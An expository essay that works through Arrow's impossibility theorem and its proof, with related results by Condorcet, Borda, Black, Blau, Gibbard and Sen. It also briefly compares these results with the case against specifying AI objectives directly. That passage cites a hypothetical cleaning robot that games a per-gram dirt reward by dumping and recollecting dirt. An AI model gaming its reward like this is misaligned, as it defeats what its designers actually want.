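# What makes Arrow's and Gibbard–Satterthwaite's results impossibility theorems, and what a theorem of equal strength about AI objectives would need

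## From testing voting rules one at a time to ruling out all of them

Social choice theory, a field of economics and political philosophy, is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known results are proofs that no method can have all of a short list of attractive properties. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the most famous of these in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Arrow's proof concerns a difficulty that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had described in 1785.

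Three voters and three alternatives are enough to produce it. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the voters rank the alternatives like this:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose the group votes on the alternatives two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

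The group therefore has no best alternative, because whichever one it picks, two of the three people prefer the same other one. Voting in rounds, with the winner of the first pair facing the remaining alternative, does produce a result, but the alternative held back for the last round always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the outcome. Cycles are fairly rare in a group this small. Three people can rank three alternatives, without ties, in 216 ways, and only 12 of these give a cycle. But a group usually has to choose a method before it knows its members' preferences, and because those 12 cases are possible, majority voting on pairs cannot guarantee a ranking.

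Suzumura (2001) writes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of the field, that Condorcet took his first extended example from economic policy. The three alternatives were that every restriction on commerce is unjust, that only restrictions made through general laws can be just, and that restrictions made by particular orders can be just.

Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and fellow member of the French Academy of Sciences, started from a different fault, this one in plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, translates Borda's example of 21 voters. One ranks the candidates A, B, C; seven rank them A, C, B; seven rank them B, C, A; and six rank them C, B, A. Plurality voting elects A, with 8 votes against 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. Borda proposed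 giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. C then gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, which reverses the plurality order.

Borda's method cannot produce a cycle, because numerical totals can always be put in order. Condorcet's three voters produce a three-way tie, at six points each. But a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Suzumura recounts that when critics raised this, Borda replied that the scheme was "only intended for honest men".

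In the 1870s Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, looked for a procedure that would elect the candidate who beats every other one head to head, and would use another rule when no such candidate exists. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a condition that guarantees such a winner under majority voting when the number of voters is odd. The condition is that the alternatives lie along a line, say from political left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they lie on either side of a favourite point.

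All of this work concerned particular procedures. Finding a defect in one doesn't show that the next one is defective, so a clever enough inventor could always hope to devise a better one.

In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly 1987), Arrow recalls a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research organization then working for the US Air Force. The philosopher Olaf Helmer was uneasy about colleagues applying game theory to the United States and the Soviet Union, because the theory assumes players with preferences and a country is not an individual. Arrow thought economists had already dealt with this and sat down to write an explanation. Majority voting was the natural way to combine preferences, but Arrow already knew that it led to cycles, and supposed that "you just have to be more ingenious". So he wrote down other rules, very probably including Borda's, and at some point tried to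 go through all possible rules systematically.

Within weeks Arrow was listing properties and asking which rules have them, instead of taking a rule and asking which properties it has. With three or more alternatives, no rule can accept whatever preferences people have, always return a ranking, follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of alternatives using only people's preferences between those two, and still avoid making one person a dictator.

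### Rules, and how many of them there are

The question depends on what counts as a rule. A *preference ordering* is a ranking that compares every pair of alternatives and contains no cycles, though it may contain ties. A cycle can include ties too. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A, majority voting ties A with B, puts B above C, and ties C with A, and no ranking fits all three results. A *profile* is a list with one preference ordering for each person, such as the three rankings in Condorcet's example. With ties allowed, three alternatives have 13 orderings, so three people have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles.

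A *mechanism* is any procedure that turns what people report or do into a collective result, which takes in bargaining and auctions as well as elections. Those that take profiles as input are *rules*, and two sorts matter here. A *social welfare function* turns each profile into one collective ranking. A *voting rule* turns each profile into one winning alternative. Borda's method can serve as either: one can rank the alternatives by their points, or take the one with the most points and add some way of breaking ties. (Economists before Arrow used "social welfare function" for something else, a formula that scores states of society by some ethical standard without any inquiry into where the standard comes from.)

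A rule in this sense is a table that gives a result for every profile in its *domain*, the set of inputs it must handle. The smallest society in which the problem arises has two people ranking three alternatives. If ties aren't allowed, there are 36 possible profiles. Each of the 36 entries can be any of six collective rankings, so there are 6³⁶ social welfare functions, or about 10²⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 300 billion years to check them all.

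Suzumura (2019), in *Reflections on Arrow's research program of social choice theory*, rejects the common remark that Arrow merely generalized Condorcet's paradox, because Arrow's result holds even with two voters, when Condorcet's cycle cannot occur. Arrow was more modest, and told Kelly that the central calculation in the first version of the proof was really Condorcet's paradox restated. The two views are compatible because the contradiction in Arrow's proof is close to Condorcet's, but Arrow derived it for all voting rules rather than just one.

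### What "axiom" means here

Social choice theorists call the properties on such a list *axioms*, or conditions. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) write that a logician's axiom is "obviously true", whereas a social choice theorist's is "obviously desirable". One of their examples is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same when voters swap ballots. Anonymity is neither true nor false, so one can only ask whether a rule ought to have it, and the answer may vary with the setting. A committee of equals will probably want it, but a company whose shareholders vote in proportion to their shares does not. Arrow called the conditions of his theorem "value judgments" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

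The proof of an impossibility theorem shows that no rule satisfies all the axioms, but only an argument about values can show that this matters. Someone who thinks one of the axioms is unreasonable can accept the proof and not be troubled by the result.

How plausible a condition looks at first is not much of a guide to its importance either. Arrow hardly noticed when he adopted the requirement that the collective ranking of two alternatives depend only on how people rank those two, because it "seemed very natural". He told Kelly that he might have been more disturbed if he had realized how crucial it was. Theorists disagree about how much to conclude from such results. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite Charles Plott, who held that people must revise their philosophical positions when an impossibility theorem shows those positions to be inconsistent, and Philippe Mongin, who warned against reading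 too much into technical results.

Axioms also lead to positive results. A *characterization* is a proof that one mechanism, or one family of mechanisms, is the only one that satisfies a given set of axioms. An *impossibility result* is a proof that no mechanism satisfies them. Adding a single axiom can turn a characterization into an impossibility result. Suzumura points out that in the two-person society above, all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators leave exactly two rules: always adopt person 1's ranking, or always adopt person 2's. Those conditions therefore characterize the two dictatorial rules, and adding the ban excludes both.

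### A record of failures and a proof

Mathematicians also rejected attempts to square the circle one by one before they ruled out all of them, and this older case took much longer. The problem is to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. In the seventeenth century, John Pell refuted a solution by the astronomer Longomontanus, and John Wallis refuted one by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Lützen (2014) observes in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature* that these refutations showed only that particular solutions were wrong.

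The French Academy of Sciences understood the distinction. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, quotes a remark from its memoirs for 1701, roughly that geometers would long ago have agreed that squaring the circle is impossible if they dared to give a verdict without absolute proof. Between 1686 and 1775 the Academy received more than three hundred papers on the problem. The one that finally prompted it to act came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who arrived at a value of 256/81 for π by taking the square root of a number to be an eighth of it. In May 1775 the Academy voted to examine no more such papers, citing among its reasons more than seventy years' experience that criticizing them was useless. Lützen lists Condorcet as the author of the declaration explaining the decision.

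The Academy was right about the circle, and its policy was surely a sensible way to save time, but the Academy had no proof. Ferdinand Lindemann supplied one in 1882.

A pattern in the failures would not have been enough to show that every voting rule fails, either. In 1656 Wallis approximated the area of a quarter-circle by adding up thin strips. He noticed that as he used more strips, the sum contained more and more square roots that could not be simplified, and he concluded that the exact area seemed "wholly inexpressible". His conclusion was sound, but it did not follow from the pattern, because the same method applied to the area under the curve y = √x between 0 and 1 also produces sums full of square roots, and that area is exactly 2/3.

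A proof that something cannot exist needs a defined class of candidates, stated conditions that a successful candidate must meet, and an argument that covers the whole class. Early writers on squaring the circle often did not define the class of candidates clearly. Lützen finds that it was not always clear what they held to be impossible, and attributes some of their quarrels to this. The class matters because Greek mathematicians had already squared the circle using special curves such as the spiral. The conditions matter just as much, because Archimedes had already given a close approximation. Nobody can square the circle exactly, in finitely many steps, with ruler and compass.

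Lindemann's result rules out every such construction without the need to check each one. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can produce only algebraic lengths, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square would need a side of √π. If √π were algebraic, π would be too, but Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic. Arrow's theorem likewise covers every social welfare function for a fixed group of people and a fixed set of three or more alternatives, and its proof uses only what must be true of any function that meets the conditions.

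Research on artificial intelligence also has a record of failures. Developers build or train many AI systems to maximize a *reward function*, which scores outcomes or actions. A system's *policy* is a complete description of how it acts in each situation. The *true reward* captures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the one the system actually gets. Suppose a designer wants a clean room and rewards a robot for each gram of dirt it picks up. The robot can then get more reward by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again than by leaving the room clean. *Direct specification* means fixing an AI system's objective in advance by stating its content in code, in words or through data. The case against it has rested largely on examples like the robot, in which someone proposes an objective and someone else finds an unwanted way to score well on it. Such examples may justify a good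 deal of pessimism, as three hundred bad papers did at the Academy, but they don't rule out objectives that no one has yet proposed. A proof would have to cover those as well, and it is much less obvious than it was for voting how to define the class of possible objectives or which conditions a safe objective has to meet.

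## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Arrow's theorem about voting covers all functions that take a profile from a fixed, finite group of people and return a collective comparison of a fixed set of alternatives. Arrow proved that none of them satisfies all five of his conditions, using only those conditions and some elementary logic.

For people numbered 1 to n, x Rᵢ y means that person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i ranks x strictly higher. R and P without a subscript have the same meanings for the collective result. A function f takes a profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns R. A profile contains no information about how strongly anyone feels. Arrow left this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

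### The five conditions

Arrow built one of the five conditions, that the result must be a ranking, into the definition of a social welfare function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it separately, which makes its effect easier to see. With that condition set aside for now, f may return any pairwise comparisons, including cycles.

*Unrestricted domain* means that f gives a result for every list of n preference orderings. Majority voting on pairs violates it if the voters accept only profiles that meet Black's condition, where the alternatives lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point on it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting turns every such profile into a ranking, but this restricted rule gives no result if some voter prefers both ends of the line to the middle.

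*Social ordering* means that R is always a preference ordering. For any x and y, either x R y or y R x (or both, which is a tie), and R is *transitive*, meaning that if x R y and y R z, then x R z. Majority voting without Black's restriction violates social ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* defines majority voting as the rule on which x R y exactly when at least as many people have x Rᵢ y as have y Rᵢ x. That definition covers every profile, but Condorcet's three voters produce a cycle, so R is not always transitive.

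*Weak Pareto* means that society respects unanimous strict preferences: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y. Arrow's 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, where he first published the theorem, mentions societies that decide by a religious code. If the code fixes the ranking regardless of what people prefer, it violates weak Pareto, because everyone might prefer the alternative it ranks last. In an example from Gaertner's textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result*, a society finds one member's opinions so unacceptable that it always adopts the opposite of that member's preferences. If everyone, including that member, prefers x to y, society ranks y above x.

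*Non-dictatorship* means that there is no person k such that, in every profile and for every pair of alternatives x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y. A rule that copies person 1's ranking violates it. So does a rule that copies person 1's strict preferences and uses person 2's ranking to break person 1's ties. Person 2 then has influence only where person 1 is indifferent.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if every person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is also the same in both. In symbols, with a prime marking the second profile, if x Rᵢ y ⇔ x Rᵢ′ y and y Rᵢ x ⇔ y Rᵢ′ x for every i, then x R y ⇔ x R′ y and y R x ⇔ y R′ x.

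Borda's method violates independence, as a pair of profiles from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows:

| | Condorcet's profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Voter 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Voter 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

In both profiles voter 1 prefers A to C, and the other two prefer C to A. Under Borda's method, A and C tie in Condorcet's profile with six points each, but in the second profile C has six points and A has five. The collective ranking of A and C changes only because of where voters put B.

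With three voters and three alternatives, each of these rules violates one condition and meets the other four. Any four of the conditions are therefore compatible, so a proof that all five cannot hold together has to use every one of them.

Arrow's theorem is that **if there are three or more alternatives and finitely many people, no function f satisfies all five conditions**. Equivalently, any f that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. The proof below establishes this second form.

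### A small case

For two people who rank three alternatives without ties, there are about 10²⁸ social welfare functions, and independence rules out nearly all of them. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* explains, it splits f into separate functions, one for each pair of alternatives, each depending only on how people rank that pair.

Two people comparing x and y may both prefer x, both prefer y, or disagree in one of two ways. Weak Pareto settles the cases in which they agree. Each kind of disagreement has two possible results, so there are four ways to decide each pair and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to decide all three pairs. Of these, 62 produce a cycle in some profile, and the other two are the dictatorships.

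Arrow came across the same difficulty while working on the first version of the proof, which assumed that nobody should be a dictator even over a single pair of alternatives. He thought this assumption was crucial, and expected it to be easy to find a rule with different dictators for different pairs. Suppose person 1 decides between A and B, and person 2 decides the other two pairs. If person 1 ranks A, B, C and person 2 ranks B, C, A, the result puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not transitive. Arrow told Kelly that "if there's transitivity that means dictatorship sort of propagates itself". The first half of the proof makes this precise.

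### Decisive groups

A group G is *decisive for x over y* if society ranks x above y whenever all members of G strictly prefer x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. When three people vote by majority, any two of them are decisive for every pair. A person who alone is decisive for every pair is a dictator.

The proof also needs a weaker notion. G is *almost decisive for x over y* if x P y whenever all members of G strictly prefer x to y and everyone outside G strictly prefers y to x. The proof must show that such a group also wins when some outsiders agree with it, because none of the five conditions states directly that extra support cannot hurt an alternative. This step is easy to overlook. For example, a proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) establishes only that a certain group is almost decisive and then treats it as decisive.

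### From one pair to every pair

The first intermediate result, or lemma, fills that gap. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and f satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence. *If a group G is almost decisive for one pair, it is decisive for every pair.* This is known as the spread, contagion or field expansion lemma.

Let G be almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Consider a profile of this form:

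- Members of G: x, y, z
- Everyone else: y above both x and z, with x and z in either order or tied

Unrestricted domain ensures that f gives a result for this profile. G is almost decisive, and all its members prefer x to y while everyone else prefers y to x, so x P y. Everyone prefers y to z, so y P z by weak Pareto. Social ordering requires P to be transitive, so x P z.

In this profile, x P z holds however people outside G rank x and z. By independence, the collective ranking of x and z depends only on how people rank those two, so x P z holds in every profile in which all members of G prefer x to z, wherever anyone ranks y. G is therefore decisive for x over z, not just almost decisive.

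A similar profile replaces x instead of y:

- Members of G: z, x, y
- Everyone else: z and y both above x, with z and y in either order or tied

Everyone prefers z to x, so z P x by weak Pareto. G is almost decisive for x over y, so x P y. The social ordering is transitive, so z P y. By independence, the same holds in every profile in which all members of G prefer z to y, so G is decisive for z over y.

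We can therefore replace either member of a pair with an alternative outside the pair. Since a decisive group is also almost decisive, we can start another replacement from the result of the first. The table shows how G becomes decisive over all six ordered pairs of x, y and z. Gaertner works through the same six steps for a single person.

| G becomes decisive for | Starting from | Members of G | Everyone else | Weak Pareto gives |
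|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over z | x over y | x, y, z | y above x and z | y P z |
| z over y | x over y | z, x, y | z and y above x | z P x |
| y over z | x over z | y, x, z | y and z above x | y P x |
| y over x | y over z | y, z, x | z above y and x | z P x |
| z over x | y over x | z, y, x | z and x above y | z P y |
| x over y | x over z | x, z, y | z above x and y | z P y |

The last row shows that G is fully decisive for the original pair. If there are more alternatives, the same two replacements cover them too. To show that G is decisive for v over w, when both are new, we replace y with w and then x with v. This completes the proof of the lemma.

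Starr and Moon (2010), in *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem*, list non-dictatorship among the lemma's assumptions, but the argument never uses it. If the lemma depended on it, the lemma could not be used to find a dictator.

### From a group to a smaller group

The second half of the proof is the contraction lemma. Under the same assumptions, *any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.*

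Let G be decisive for every pair. Divide its members in any way into two groups, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each. By unrestricted domain, f must give a result for this profile:

- Members of G₁: x, y, z
- Members of G₂: y, z, x
- Everyone else: z, x, y

These are Condorcet's three rankings, with groups in place of the three voters. (The argument still works if G is the whole electorate, in which case nobody has the last ranking.) Everyone in G prefers y to z, so y P z.

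By social ordering, f must also compare x with z, so either x P z or z R x.

Suppose x P z. The members of G₁ prefer x to z, and everyone else strictly prefers z to x. By independence, x P z in every profile where people have these preferences between x and z. G₁ is therefore almost decisive for x over z and, by the spread lemma, it is decisive for every pair.

Now suppose z R x. Since y P z and the social ordering is transitive, y P x. The members of G₂ prefer y to x, and everyone else strictly prefers x to y. By independence, G₂ is almost decisive for y over x, and by the spread lemma it is decisive for every pair.

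One of the two smaller groups is therefore decisive whatever f does with x and z. Which one it is depends on f.

Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the spread lemma needs transitivity only for strict social preference, since it always combines two strict comparisons. The contraction lemma also needs transitivity for ties, because z may be tied with x.

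### Down to one person

By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. By the contraction lemma, any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Since the electorate is finite, applying the lemma repeatedly must eventually leave a decisive group of one. For a million voters, this takes at most 20 steps if we divide the group as evenly as possible each time. The remaining person is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator, which contradicts non-dictatorship, so no function satisfies all five conditions.

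The argument needs a finite electorate. With infinitely many people, there could be an endless series of smaller and smaller decisive groups that never reaches a single person. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) cites a theorem by Peter Fishburn that the other conditions do not imply a dictator when the electorate is infinite.

The rules that meet four of the conditions each make the proof fail at a different step. Under a religious code, no group is decisive for every pair, not even the whole electorate, so the descent to smaller decisive groups can't begin. *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) describes every rule that the other conditions allow when weak Pareto is dropped and there are no ties. The alternatives fall into blocks whose order never changes. Within a block of three or more, the collective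 ranking is either one particular person's ranking or its exact reverse. People can settle the order by voting only in a block of two. Weak Pareto therefore excludes fixed codes, reversed dictators and mixtures of the two, which few people would want.

Under majority voting among three voters, any two are decisive, but the proof's step from a decisive pair to a single decisive voter fails because majority preference need not be transitive. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, respectively. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so transitivity would require y P x. But voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y. This cycle cannot occur if only Black's single-peaked profiles are allowed. In those profiles the alternatives lie on a line and no voter ranks the middle one of any three last, whereas in Condorcet's profile above, each alternative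 is ranked last by some voter.

The proof fails for Borda's method at the step that uses independence. Suppose voter 1 ranks A, B, C and voters 2 and 3 rank B, C, A. B gets eight points, and A and C get five each, so the method ranks B above A, as voters 2 and 3 do. If the method satisfied independence, it would rank B above A whenever voters 2 and 3 preferred B to A and voter 1 preferred A to B. But if voter 1 ranks A, C, B and the other two rank B, A, C, then A and B tie at seven points.

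### Why two alternatives are different

When there are only two alternatives and at least two people, majority rule meets all five conditions. It gives a result for every profile, and that result is a ranking because a cycle needs at least three alternatives. If everyone prefers one alternative to the other, the preferred one wins. Nobody is a dictator, because the others can outvote any one person, or force a tie if there are only two people. Independence holds because there is no third alternative to affect the result.

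With only two alternatives, both lemmas fail. The spread lemma needs a third alternative, z, to substitute into the pair, and the contraction lemma needs a profile that ranks three alternatives. When three people vote by majority, any two of them still form a decisive group, but it doesn't follow that one of the two is decisive alone.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and breaks a tie whenever one voter shifts towards either side. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* points out that when no voter's ranking contains ties, Arrow's theorem characterizes dictatorship for three or more alternatives just as May's characterizes majority rule for two. Many people would regard May's result as a justification of democracy, but with just one more alternative, the corresponding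 result looks like the opposite.

### Arrow's first statement and its correction

Arrow's original 1950 article has two conditions in place of weak Pareto. *Positive association* means that if x rises or stays where it is in everyone's ranking, and nothing else changes, then in the social ranking x stays above every alternative it was above before. *Non-imposition* means that for every pair of alternatives x and y, some set of individual rankings puts y above x in the social ranking.

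Weak Pareto follows from non-imposition, positive association and independence. By non-imposition, the social ranking puts x above y in some profile. If x is then moved to the top of everyone's ranking, everyone prefers x to y, and positive association keeps x above y in the social ranking. By independence, the social ranking puts x above y in every profile in which everyone prefers x to y.

The 1950 article also has a weaker domain condition. It requires only that there be three alternatives that people can rank in any order. Arrow gave a correct proof for two people and exactly three alternatives. He first shows that if the two people disagree about any pair, society must be indifferent between them, because otherwise the person who got their way would be a dictator. Now suppose person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so society does too. They disagree about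 y and z, so society is indifferent between those two and therefore prefers x to z. But they also disagree about x and z, so society must be indifferent between them, which is a contradiction.

Arrow then stated the theorem for three *or more* alternatives, reasoning that a rule that can't exist for three can't exist for more. The mistake was to keep the weaker domain condition in the 1951 book. The mathematician Julian Blau noticed it while working at Stanford and published the correction in 1957. Arrow told Kelly that the discovery came as a surprise.

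A simple example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are two people and four alternatives, A, B, C and D. Each person may rank A, B and C in any order, but always puts D first or last. The rule orders A, B and C as person 1 does, and puts D first or last as person 2 does. The result is always a ranking, and the rule satisfies positive association, non-imposition and independence. Yet there is no dictator over all four alternatives, because person 1 decides the order of A, B and C and person 2 decides where D goes. Person 1 is a dictator over the three alternatives that people can rank freely, but the original condition excluded only dictators over all the alternatives.

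This cannot happen with an unrestricted domain, because the spread lemma could then use profiles that put D between other alternatives, and person 1's power over A and B would extend to D. In the book's second edition (1963), Arrow therefore required f to handle every possible profile. He also replaced positive association and non-imposition with weak Pareto.

Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but objected that Blau's revised theorem used far stronger assumptions than Arrow's and so seemed to lose much of its practical significance. Murakami also argued that the original error was less serious than it looked. The objection has some merit, since a theorem that assumes a larger domain applies to fewer situations. But the example with D shows that the 1951 statement was false, so it needed some stronger assumption.

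### Other proofs

Most proofs follow the route above. Cato noted in 2013 that they usually prove the spread lemma first and then the contraction lemma. Cato also described an alternative that starts from a smallest decisive group and needs no separate spread lemma.

John Geanakoplos published a different proof in 2005. Gaertner's version begins with everyone ranking a first and b last, so society ranks a first. Then b moves to the top of person 1's ranking, then person 2's, and so on. Once everyone ranks b first, society must rank b above a by weak Pareto, so there is some person m whose change first puts b above a in society's ranking. Further rearrangements, most of which rely on independence, show that m is a dictator. This proof doesn't need decisive groups, and it gives a way to find the dictator, which is to change people's rankings one at a time until society's ranking of a and b reverses.

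Feys (2019), in *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument*, credits Gil Kalai with the first proof to take a really different approach, using Fourier analysis. Feys adds another, based on a fixed-point theorem for functions that bring points closer together. Livson and Prokopenko describe D'Antoni's 2025 proof as centred on Condorcet's paradox and limited to strict rankings, and they extend it to rankings with ties. Computers have checked several proofs of Arrow's theorem line by line.

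## Whether Arrow's conditions are mild, and what each one excludes

Nobody disputes the proof of Arrow's theorem, so anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion has to reject one of the five conditions or part of the framework in which Arrow stated them. How reasonable a condition looks depends partly on what the rule is for. An election turns ballots into a result, whereas a planner who ranks policies by how well people would fare under them may know a good deal that ballots don't show.

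### Unrestricted domain

Arrow defended unrestricted domain by arguing that if we choose a rule before we know anything about people's tastes, it has to work for whatever tastes they turn out to have. The condition concerns only preferences among a fixed set of alternatives, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't require a rule to handle new alternatives.

The argument loses its force once we do know something. Arrow accepted this, and mentioned economists who assume that people care only about their own consumption. If selfish people are dividing a pie, a rule never has to handle a profile in which someone wants a smaller slice. But this knowledge doesn't save majority voting. Suppose three selfish people can divide the pie in three ways:

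| | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2/3 | 1/3 | nothing |
| y | nothing | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| z | 1/3 | nothing | 2/3 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer y to x, persons 1 and 3 prefer z to y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer x to z, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Black's condition, that preferences are *single-peaked*, does save it. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge:

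- Papa: hot, warm, cold
- Mama: cold, warm, hot
- Baby: warm, hot, cold

These preferences are single-peaked on the order cold, warm, hot, because nobody ranks warm last. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold, so the majority ranks warm first, hot second and cold last.

The same thing happens with any odd number of voters whose rankings are single-peaked along one line and contain no ties. If we order the voters by where their favourites lie on the line, the middle one is the *median voter*, whose favourite we call m. Voters whose favourite is m or lies to its left all prefer m to anything on its right, and they are more than half the voters. By the same reasoning, m beats everything on its left. If we remove m, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so we can repeat the argument to find second place, and so on until the ranking is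 complete.

Ties can spoil the result when the number of voters is even, for example when one of two voters ranks A, B, C and the other ranks B, C, A. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter, a fixed extra ballot that is single-peaked along the same line as the others. If the phantom ranks B, A, C, the majority ranking is B, A, C.

Sen found a weaker condition that still guarantees transitive majority preferences. Among any three alternatives, there must be one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Whether real preferences meet this condition is an empirical question. Some political scientists expect discussion to make preferences more likely to meet it, by leading people to see an issue along the same left–right line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, surveys of citizens before and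 after organized deliberation are consistent with this idea, but it needs more research.

So unrestricted domain is too strong a condition for some decisions, and dropping it can avoid the impossibility. But excluding a few bizarre profiles is not enough, because Arrow's result also holds under weaker domain conditions. We need to know that people's preferences have a good deal in common.

### Social ordering

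Arrow at first argued that society's preferences should form a ranking because the collective result should reflect rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected in a 1954 article that this transfers a property of individuals to society. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems confused, but Condorcet's example shows that a majority can have these preferences when no voter is confused. Buchanan wrote in the article that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day…*). In a later chapter, *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, he and Gordon Tullock ask whether the decision-maker in collective action is the collectivity or only the individuals who take part. If it is only the individuals, we have no obvious reason to expect the results of their votes to form a ranking.

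In the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow gave a different reason, that a group's choice should not depend on the path by which the group reaches it. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. A group might split the alternatives into smaller sets, choose from each set by majority vote, and then choose among the winners. The choice is path independent if the result is the same however the group splits the alternatives. Majority voting fails this test in Condorcet's example, where the agenda decides the winner. Arrow's second reason answers Buchanan fairly well, since a committee that doesn't believe in any social utility may still care whether its chair can fix the outcome.

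Path independence requires less than a full social ordering, however. Plott showed that it is enough for strict social preference to be transitive, even if ties are not. Sen had already found a rule of this kind that meets Arrow's other conditions. It ranks x at least as high as y unless everyone strictly prefers y to x. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A, the rule puts B above C but ties A with both. Sen admitted that few people would find the rule attractive, because it treats almost every disagreement as a tie.

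Any other rule of this kind has a similar defect. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, proved that if we keep Arrow's other conditions but don't require ties to be transitive, every rule is a *liberum veto oligarchy*. A group of oligarchs gets its way whenever its members agree, and society never strictly prefers one alternative to another if any oligarch has the opposite strict preference. The name refers to the old Polish parliament, where a single member could block any law.

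We can prove this with the spread lemma, which needs transitivity only for strict preferences and therefore still holds. Let G and H be decisive groups, and consider this profile:

- Members of both G and H: x, y, z
- Members of G only: z, x, y
- Members of H only: y, z, x
- Everyone else: z, y, x

Suppose G and H are decisive groups, everyone in G prefers x to y, and everyone in H prefers y to z. Suppose also that only people in both groups prefer x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x. Society ranks x above y and y above z, and so x above z. The groups must overlap, because otherwise everyone would prefer z to x and weak Pareto would put z above x. The people in the overlap are almost decisive for x over z and, by the spread lemma, decisive for every pair. The overlap of any two decisive groups is therefore decisive. In a finite electorate, it follows that the people who belong to every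 decisive group, the oligarchs, are themselves a decisive group.

To see that each oligarch has a veto, suppose that one of them, i, prefers x to y but society ranks y above x. Keep everyone's preferences between x and y the same, and place z so that i ranks x, z, y and everyone else ranks z above both x and y. Society ranks z above y by weak Pareto and y above x by independence, so it ranks z above x. Everyone except i prefers z to x, while i prefers x to z, so the group of everyone except i is decisive. This is impossible, because i belongs to every decisive group.

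A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, while Sen's rule makes everyone an oligarch. A rule with few oligarchs is undemocratic, but one with many rarely ranks any option above another. Leaving disputed pairs unranked instead of tied is no more helpful to a group that has to choose. If the group gives up social ordering altogether, it can keep majority voting, but it then needs a way to choose when there is a cycle.

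### Weak Pareto

Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could justify rejecting weak Pareto. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives a more reasonable justification, starting from the idea that some choices are nobody else's business, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly, however much the neighbours mind. Sen uses a very weak form of this idea, requiring only that at least two people each have one pair of alternatives over which their own preference settles the social ranking.

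In Sen's example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (x), Lewd reads it (y), or nobody does (z). Lewd would most like Prude to read it and ranks x, y, z. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it, and ranks z, x, y. If Lewd may decide whether to read it, society ranks y above z. If Prude may decide whether to read it, society ranks z above x. But both prefer x to y, so weak Pareto puts x above y and completes a cycle. Sen proved, without using independence, that no rule can satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and this minimal liberty while always avoiding cycles.

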